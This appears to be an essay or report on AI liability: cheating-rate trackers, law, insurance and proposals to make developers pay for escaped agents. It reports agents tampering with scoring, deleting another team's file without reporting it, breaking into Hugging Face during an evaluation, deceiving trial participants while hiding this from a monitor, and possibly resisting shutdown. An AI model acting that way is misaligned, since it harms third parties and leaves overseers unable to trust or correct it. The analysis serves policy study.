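Customers can now compare how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which is one measure of control. On 1 December, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker whose tests include one for cheating. A model's score on this test is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

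| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven that cheated least often all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell agents to businesses, which have good reason to want honest ones, so customer demand may partly explain the low rates. But Google also sells to businesses, and one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A company's overall reputation cannot explain a gap between two of its own products. Perhaps buyers use the cheaper Flash models for simple jobs in which cheating matters less. Google may also have learned how to train models not to cheat by the time it built the newer one. Differences in what developers know how to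 do could also account for much of the gap between companies.

If buyers cared strongly about control and were well informed, a model that cheated in half its runs should be hard to sell as an agent. But buyers could not see these scores until December, and cheating is easy to miss when the finished work looks right. Even the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses another AI model to look for cheating in records of what agents did, treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor can miss cases. The next round of models will be a better test of demand because customers can now compare scores. If the worst scores fall quickly, pressure from buyers will be a more plausible cause.

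If a developer trains its agents not to cheat because customers want that, the training could also protect outsiders. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on an evaluation, so such training may make another break-in less likely. This is the best evidence that what customers pay for overlaps with what the public needs. However, a model might still learn to behave well in tests like Gray Swan's and less well elsewhere.

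But the public needs more of this control than customers do. A business might be satisfied with an agent that cheats in 0.8 percent of difficult cases, since it can check important work and correct the mistakes. At that rate, the agent would cheat 8,000 times in a million such cases, and a single instance could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Once an agent is reliable enough for its buyers, the developer has little commercial reason to pay for the much greater reliability that would protect everyone else.

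All this fits Trout's view that the market mainly rewards control that customers notice in their own work. Outsiders get whatever protection comes with it. That may be very little when a developer tests its next model on a badly isolated network, because the danger comes from a model that customers can't buy yet.

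## What AI companies could be made to pay: law, assets and insurance

Customers and investors give a developer little reason to protect strangers, so most of the pressure to do so has to come from the law. Victims of an escaped AI agent would first have to win a kind of case with few precedents in American courts. They would then have to collect from a company whose bank balance may be a small fraction of its stock-market value.

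### What a stranger would have to prove

In the United States, the victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates their kind of loss. The developer could contest all four points after an agent's escape, whereas the argument after a truck hits a pedestrian is usually about whether the driver was careful.

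An AI company could, for example, blame the customer who gave the agent its instructions. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the think tank Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

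The rule on financial losses may matter more. Courts in many states do not make a careless company pay strangers for lost income unless it also injured them or damaged their property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a leak at a gas storage facility drove thousands of households out of the area. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent had disabled payment systems might likewise recover nothing. Much of the damage in the $1 trillion example could be lost income of this kind, so the developer might owe far less than the harm it caused, even if it had enough money to pay for all of it.

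Victims could also claim that the agent was a defective product, for which its maker can be strictly liable. But when the alleged defect is in the design, courts in many states ask whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design. The company settled before trial, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

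State safety laws add little to what AI companies could be made to pay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes between July and September. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Victims can't sue under either law, but if they sued for negligence, a developer that had broken its own published plan would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful.

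The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make some claims easier. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume part of the case in their favour.

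The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use only for work or data they use professionally. A patient who was hurt when an agent cut off a hospital's power might have a claim, but a company like Hugging Face would not. Developers also have a defence if they had not yet put the product on the market, so the directive would probably not have applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face during a test. In most countries, a developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might succeed for a failure of control that researchers do not yet understand.

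### The argument over a liability shield

In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, accused AI companies of asking the government to excuse them from liability. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent called the idea "good business for them, bad business for the American people" and refused it. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

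This description of the request comes from Bessent, and OpenAI has denied that it needs an exemption. Bessent also spoke as if the labs had announced a 10 percent chance of destroying the world. That figure seems to come from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who said the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years was low, at most 10 percent.

On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by its models, President Trump's new AI task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. It threatened unspecified consequences. According to Eastland, the administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but legal experts doubt that it is strong enough.

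Several senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would encourage companies to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The prospect of prison could deter an executive whose company had already lost everything. *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked for mandatory checks on AI and delayed training its next model.

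Bessent's refusal leaves the law unchanged. Companies therefore keep their incentive to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, which a liability shield would have weakened. But the refusal does not increase the amount a ruined company can pay.

### How much money victims could reach

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives an unusually full account of its finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. At the share price of 4 December, its shares were worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly 17 times the amount it had on hand. The table compares Anthropic with other developers, using the latest available figures for each.

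| Developer | Cash and similar assets | Value of all its shares |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | $127 billion (end of 2025) | about $4 trillion (January 2026) |
| Anthropic | $131 billion (October 2026) | about $2.2 trillion (December 2026) |
| OpenAI | not public | $852 billion (March 2026) |
| Character.AI | $50–100 million, counting all assets | $1 billion (2023) |

Victims could collect the amounts in the middle column, plus whatever the business was still worth after the disaster. For Anthropic, the total might not be much more than its cash. If a catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage and destroyed the company's business, its $131 billion in cash would pay for 13 percent of the damage. Even if the company had received all $81 billion from November's share sale, its cash would cover only about a fifth. It received less than that because existing shareholders were also selling.

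Other creditors would want a share of it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Fortune's report on the company's November filing puts all its future spending commitments at $895 billion. A bankrupt company can abandon such contracts, but the suppliers can then claim damages alongside the victims. If the suppliers rented the chips to someone else and still claimed $300 billion, victims owed $1 trillion would receive about $101 billion of the $131 billion.

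Anthropic's owners would lose far more than the victims could collect. In the earlier worked example, owners with $2.2 trillion at stake would spend $14.8 billion on control and leave a 0.45 percent chance of disaster. If they had only the $131 billion at stake, they would spend nothing. For a company like this, most of the incentive to be careful comes from franchise value rather than from the damages victims could collect.

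Alphabet is different because most of its profit comes from advertising, and people would probably keep using its search engine after a disaster caused by its AI. A bankruptcy court can give creditors the shares in a company that is still running, so victims could end up owning a business that made about $132 billion in profit in 2025. If profits stayed at that level, they would total $1 trillion in eight years. Victims might not have to pierce the corporate veil, because the Google subsidiary that offers the Gemini models also runs the search engine.

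The same diversification weakens Alphabet's other incentive, the fear of losing its AI business. That loss would ruin Anthropic even if nobody sued, whereas Alphabet might lose only part of its value. Alphabet's caution therefore depends more on the threat of lawsuits, and courts can also take more from it. But even Alphabet could not pay the damages from a $20 trillion disaster.

OpenAI publishes no balance sheet. According to The Next Web, it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion between July and September. The money available to victims would therefore depend partly on how recently it had raised more from investors. Start-ups usually have even smaller reserves, and a disaster could drive away the investors who fund them.

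Victims would probably recover the least money from developers of freely downloadable models, unless the developer was a large company such as Meta or Google. Once people have copied such a model, its developer cannot recall it or switch it off. Whoever removed its safeguards and let it run uncontrolled might have few assets. Many of the most capable downloadable models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, so American victims might have to seek assets the developer holds outside China.

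### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurance could add to what victims collect, and insurers could encourage developers to take care by charging careless ones more. But Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

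Companies list almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they leave out, so the warning is poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Its implication about insurers is easier to believe because it is consistent with Trout's estimate that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover.

Developers have already had trouble insuring against losses much smaller than a catastrophe would cause. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for the lawsuits it faced, according to EconoFact. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are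 promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, as Trout notes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a business's AI agent harmed a stranger, the business might have no cover, leaving the victim with one fewer source of compensation.

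Insurers lack reliable data on how often AI causes large losses. They also prefer risks that strike their customers at different times, as house fires do. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

The market may improve. Semafor, a news site, compares AI with hacking, which insurers struggled to price in the 2010s. After massive losses, they raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk. Start-ups such as the one Trout works for hope to do the same for AI. This could work for mistakes that happen often enough for insurers to measure the risk, but not for catastrophes.

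A developer without insurance must pay a $1 billion claim from its own cash, so it has more reason to prevent the harm than an insured developer, unless the insurer watches the developer closely and sets the premium accordingly. For a trillion-dollar disaster, the size of the policy hardly matters to the developer, because it would be ruined either way. In that case, a lack of insurance mainly means going without the outside inspection that an insurer with billions at stake would probably insist on.

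### Character.AI's creditors

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that often imitate celebrities or fictional characters. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched it in 2021, and within about a year it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that its bots sent children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

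Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

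Character.AI would have been in financial trouble even without the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, puts its computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, its assets would have lasted six months to a year, even if it could have sold them all at full value. Many employees had also left because they doubted it would survive.

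In the December auction, the investment vehicle Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. The company valued that bid at more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), but only $24.7 million of it is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims that the company holds and a licence to some of its technology. A court will decide at a hearing on 7 and 8 December whether the sales go through (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

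Injured families are normally paid alongside suppliers, after secured lenders and the lawyers and advisers who handle the bankruptcy. The filing also pauses lawsuits against the company, and the buyer in a sale like this usually takes the assets free of old claims. Families the company has not yet paid would therefore depend on the sale proceeds and any other money the company has left. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the October court filings it reviewed about how the bankruptcy would treat the lawsuits.

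The two bids would bring in at most $44.7 million in cash. If the company owed exactly $50 million, none of it to secured lenders, creditors would get 89 cents on the dollar before costs. If it owed injured families another $50 million, each creditor, including the families, would get about 45 cents on the dollar. Adams called the auction a success for all the company's stakeholders, but it is not yet clear whether that includes the families.

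Some of what the company is selling is sensitive user data. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data include chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Court restrictions on what a buyer could do with the data would protect those users but might leave less money for the families who are owed compensation.

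In 2024, long before the bankruptcy, Google rehired the company's founders and bought a licence to its technology in a deal that The Wall Street Journal valued at $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to buying out shareholders, who therefore took their gains before the company ran out of money. The families had also sued Google, which joined the settlement, but victims of a small developer may not have a defendant like Google.

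The harm in these cases fell on users, and the bots had not escaped anyone's control. One bankruptcy with several causes also cannot show that the threat of lawsuits is too weak. While it was still in business, Character.AI responded to the lawsuits by directing users to mental-health resources and stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Those precautions came too late for the families who had sued, and a developer whose first serious failure is a catastrophe will have no chance to learn from it.

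### Leaders' warnings as evidence

In November 2026 the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity as evidence of the danger.

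Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under California's main unfair-competition law, but they can ask a court to stop the practice they are challenging. Such an order could take away a developer's future profits before any disaster, without victims having to collect from a bankrupt company. To sue, however, plaintiffs must show that the practice has already cost them money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear is still in the future.

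Warnings can also help plaintiffs in ordinary lawsuits. Negligence depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a company whose chief executive has publicly described an AI escaping control would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. If the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it, a jury may also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned shareholders that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, predicted that lawyers would cite the filing's phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

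Company lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that their colleagues should say less. DuPont had reason to keep its staff from writing about PFOA, and an AI developer has much the same reason to discourage its researchers from publishing estimates of the chance of disaster. Bessent's use of Hubinger's 10 percent estimate shows that publishing one can also hurt a company politically. If researchers said less, it would be harder for regulators to know what to look for and for insurers to set premiums.

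Staying silent also carries legal risks. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious danger from them, and a jury may punish a cover-up more severely than an honest mistake. Companies will therefore probably keep including general warnings in their prospectuses. They are more likely to withhold specific information, such as an internal estimate of how often a model tries to evade its monitors, even though this would be much more useful to outsiders.

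Anthropic's filing is already somewhat like this. According to Chakravorti, about 30 percent of it concerns risks, but Anthropic treats harms to the public as possible costs to the company. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warns that delaying a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Either fear of lawsuits or the wish to sell shares could explain that.

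## Legal ways to put the loss back on developers

If a developer cannot pay for a disaster, increasing the damages it owes afterward does little to make it more careful. Some proposals from legal scholars would charge developers before a disaster happens, and others would collect from another party that can pay. The table shows which of the three sizes of harm each proposal could address.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | Harm it could reach |
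|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | After a smaller accident | All three sizes, if smaller accidents come first |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | Every year | Harm up to the policy limit |
| Government indemnity with risk-based fees | The developer, through fees | Every year | All three sizes |
| Shared residual liability | The developer's rivals | After the disaster | Ruinous harm, up to what the industry can pay |
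| Unlimited shareholder liability | Shareholders | After the disaster | Ruinous harm, up to what shareholders own |
| Safety regulation | The developer, through the cost of complying | Before any harm | All three sizes |

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse. The added damages would make the developer pay for the risk of the worse outcome.

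Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 0.1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, or $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm. If the same conduct also causes two smaller accidents on average, the court should add $500 million to the damages in each case. The developer then pays an extra $1 billion on average, before any catastrophe and while it still has the money. The method could therefore cover even harm that would leave nobody alive to sue.

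Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its operators and from a weaker AI that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $2 billion of expected harm, so each participant receives another $20 million.

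The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If 500 near misses happened for every $1 trillion catastrophe, an extra $2 billion in damages for each near miss would be enough. If only five happened, the extra damages would have to be $200 billion each. That is more than the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand in October, so the developer would be unable to pay for the near miss too. Weil accepts that liability works badly if developers expect few warning events. A system that behaved well until it was able to cause a catastrophe might give no warning.

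American courts would also have to change their rules. They now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the constitutional limit would be harder to avoid.

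Juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. If one expert said 0.02 percent and another said 2 percent, the award in the clinical trial case could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

A more serious problem is that developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. OpenAI might not have disclosed the Hugging Face break-in if it had expected a $2 billion judgment. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document dangers, and treat this work as evidence of care. Even ordinary negligence law can discourage such work. A penalty for concealment would also help, but if an outsider had a one-in-four chance of discovering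 a near miss, the penalty would have to be at least four times the award to deter concealment.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical rule in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that people lose control of it. Under Hanson's rule, the developer would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm done, M is a fixed minimum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson lists eight signs, including self-improvement, deception, theft and fighting the owners for control. If M were $10 million and F were 3, an accident that did $1 million of harm would cost the developer $33 million if it involved one sign and $891 million if it involved four.

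Under Hanson's rule, the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but whoever sets M and F has to make a similar judgment in advance. The rule is more predictable than Weil's but less precise, because one accident may have come closer to disaster than another with the same signs. Like Weil's rule, it depends on warning events and gives developers a reason to hide them.

### Compulsory insurance

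Trout would require the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, so they would pay premiums every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The policies could not exclude disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not buy its policy from an insurer it owned.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for policies up to a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about what Anthropic took in each day between July and September. But Trout expects insurers would refuse to write policies much above $500 million unless the government pressed them.

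The premium itself would do little to close the gap between private and public losses. In the earlier worked example, the developer left a 0.67 percent chance of disaster. Halving that chance would cost the developer $6.9 billion and save the insurer about $7 million in expected claims on a $2 billion policy. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving in lower premiums, the developer would have no reason to spend the money.

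Trout doubts that insurance would do much about the largest developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. He thinks other problems matter more: founders underestimate rare dangers, companies race for market share, and each company underinvests in safety research that would also help its rivals. Insurers could help by inspecting developers, funding research and refusing to cover companies that ignore basic precautions. If Trout is right, insurance could make developers safer even if it left most of the loss with the public.

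### The nuclear precedent

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957. It has two main layers of compensation (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and a surcharge can be added to them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission). The table uses figures from February 2025.

| Source of money | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Insurance on the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
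| Up to $158 million from the operator of each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion |
| A surcharge of up to 5 percent on those payments | $0.75 billion |
| Whatever further relief Congress approves | No fixed amount |

Operators therefore owe at most about $16 billion in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) notes that no accident had ever used up the first layer, not even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the later layers were untested.

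Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because nuclear companies do not pay the full cost of a possible major accident, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Supporters reply that victims can count on money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide, or might provide more slowly. Both could be right. A small company that could never have paid $16 billion gains little from the cap, and its victims gain a great deal from the shared fund. But the cap protects a company that could have paid more than that.

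If Congress capped AI developers' liability at $16 billion, victims of an Anthropic disaster could collect far less than the company's $131 billion. In 2024, Trout proposed avoiding this by setting the cap well above what developers could pay and requiring them to insure against the liability. Liability would be strict and fall only on the developer, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer or its customer. But the cap might need to be around $200 billion, ten times the most insurance Trout thinks any company can buy.

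Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system. He wants developers to keep bearing the tail risk so that they have a reason to find out how to reduce it. He thinks the Price-Anderson system makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims.

Other proposals keep the layers but change who pays for them. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for rare, extreme ones. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) would raise money through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These investors could supply more money than insurers alone and would have a reason to demand tougher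 safety standards.

The compulsory government indemnity proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* fits Shavell's diagnosis best. Each developer would pay the government a fee based on the expected harm from its systems, including harm that no insurer could cover. A developer whose systems had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pay $1 billion a year. Because the fee works like a tax on risk, it could include even the risk of extinction, after which nobody could make a claim. If the fee were accurate, the developer in the worked example would spend $36.9 billion on control instead of $11.0 billion, because every reduction in expected harm would lower its fee by the same amount.

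The fee is hard to set. The government would survey experts, including the developers, and score their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. This can encourage experts to say what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong. In the 2023 survey that Friedman cites, a tenth of the experts put the chance of an extinction-level event at 25 percent or more. That is at least five times the median answer, so a fee based on their estimates would also be at least five times as high.

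### When insurers reduce risk

Trout's 2025 paper reviews when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh the carelessness that insurance can encourage. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it does little good, and sometimes does harm, when accidents are small and frequent, but it seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

One reason is that insurers pay more attention to customers who could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He therefore expects little from a law that required thousands of AI companies to buy small policies, since insurers could simply wait for claims and adjust their prices.

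Specialist insurers also tend to prevent more losses than general ones. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the liability cover that nuclear plants must buy, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what they find. An insurer with competitors has less reason to pay for safety research, because once the research has made its customers safer, a rival can offer them lower prices.

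A monopoly could have the opposite effect under a negligence rule. Courts often judge a company by its industry's normal practice, so an insurer that covered every developer could save money by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer has to pay even if the developer followed normal practice.

Insurers must also be able to price the risk, which they have done fairly well for dangers they had thought about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 without much trouble, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Insurers have now thought about loss of control, although they still lack data on it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government should require them to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it has long required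 for terrorist attacks.

Even with such exercises, insurers may not be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout concedes this, but argues that rough premiums based on the size and use of a company's systems could still discourage it from deploying them too widely. Such premiums could also discourage a careful developer as much as a careless one.

Insurers at least lose money if they misjudge a risk. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, Weil uses this point to argue against private verifiers that developers would hire to certify their safety. He points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay when a customer injures someone.

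### Making rivals pay for one another

Price-Anderson's second layer makes every nuclear operator help pay for another operator's accident. Friedman would apply this idea to AI, without a fixed cap. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe a larger share, under a formula that might be based on their computing power, model size and AI revenue.

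In the first example, the escaped agent's victims were left with $970 billion in unpaid losses. If four rivals could each contribute $100 billion, the victims would get another $400 billion. But the owners of the company that caused the disaster would lose no more than before, because the rivals would pay only after it had run out of money. The rivals, however, would have a new reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common precautions. Friedman would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

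Shared liability could also weaken a developer's reason to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, a penalty worth half the prize cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 17 percent when only the team that caused it had to pay. If both teams had to pay it, the chance would be 25 percent. The monitoring and cooperation that Friedman expects, which the model leaves out, would have to make up for this weaker incentive.

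Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company goes bankrupt, for example to save a company close to a breakthrough in safety research. This would give developers a new reason to take risks, since a company that caused harm could stay in business while its rivals bore some of the cost. Friedman suggests treating the payments as loans, which would reduce the problem if the company could repay them.

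Developers facing shared liability might set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose one that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. To persuade developers to join, Trout (2025) suggests that the government require them to have insurance. It would also threaten to make commercial insurers provide that insurance jointly, at a higher price, if developers did not organise a mutual themselves.

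Trout, Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest in a law requiring developers to buy insurance, because it would probably create customers for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the company, which develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need, as the three explain in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Trout now works there too, although he states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research for his 2025 paper before joining and that the company did not fund it.

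The nuclear industry partly supports their idea. Nuclear operators own a mutual whose members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The institute once helped get a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that warnings had been ignored. But most American utilities were local monopolies when they set up the institute, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and have more to hide. Friedman points out that large law firms also compete and still run mutuals together, though their mistakes seldom reveal trade secrets, as an AI developer's might.

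### Making shareholders pay

Ending limited liability for torts, as Hansmann and Kraakman propose, would be the most direct way to make a developer's owners pay. California had a similar rule until 1931, which made shareholders liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings.

The liability would affect the company's value before any disaster. If investors in the $100 billion developer thought an escape had a 1-in-100 chance of leaving them with a $970 billion bill, they would value the company at about $9.7 billion less. If better controls cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the discount would fall to about $1 billion. Managers could therefore raise the company's value by almost $9 billion by convincing investors that the controls worked. Parent companies are shareholders too, so they could no longer avoid the cost of an accident by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary.

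Investors would look for ways to avoid the bill, such as holding their shares through foreign companies with few other assets. Many of those who remained liable could not pay. A founder with a fifth of the shares would owe $194 billion just after losing most of their fortune. The threat of losing the rest might still make the founder more careful, as it seems to have done with New England's bankers. But it would add nothing to the founder's fear of a disaster that would kill them, and the proposal is politically difficult because many small investors would also face ruin.

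### Liability or regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment, so courts develop new rules slowly. A victim of computer crime may never learn that AI was involved. Judges and juries may lack the expertise to decide whether a developer was careful, and the experts who advise them may have close ties to the industry. Judges also sometimes limit damages that they consider unfairly large.

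They also point out that the developer most eager to release a system may be the one that most underestimates its risks, in which case liability would do little to deter it. A safety rule would apply to that developer however small it thought the risks were.

Weil replies that regulators face many of the same problems. They also have to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, before there has been a failure to learn from. They can require known precautions, but are poorly placed to make companies discover new ones. Strict liability rewards a developer for finding a better precaution even if no regulator has thought of it. To deal with slow courts, Weil would have legislatures set the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the damages they expect to pay. He would also require insurance, so that a more cautious company, the insurer, had to approve the risk.

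Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could discourage useful AI, because developers would pay for all the harm they caused but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would instead subsidise the useful research directly and still make developers pay for the danger.

Despite this disagreement, both sides want legislation and see a possible role for compulsory insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep lawsuits alongside regulation because companies can influence regulators and technology can change faster than their rules. The main question is whether regulators know which precautions to require. Before the break-ins of 2026, regulators could have required developers to isolate the networks on which they test hacking agents, and inspectors could have checked that they did. But inspectors cannot yet check whether a much more capable system would accept being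 shut down.

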